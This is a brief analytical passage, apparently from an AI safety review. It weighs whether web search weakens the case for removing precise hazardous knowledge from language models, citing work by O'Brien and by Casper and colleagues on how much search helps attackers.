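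Web search may weaken the case for keeping even precise knowledge out of a model, since the model can look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right page could read it without a model's help. That is only partly reassuring, because a model can also search for the page, explain it and combine it with others, and web access was one of the main reasons OpenAI's biology version improved. But human experts find better answers online than novices do, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may also search badly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.
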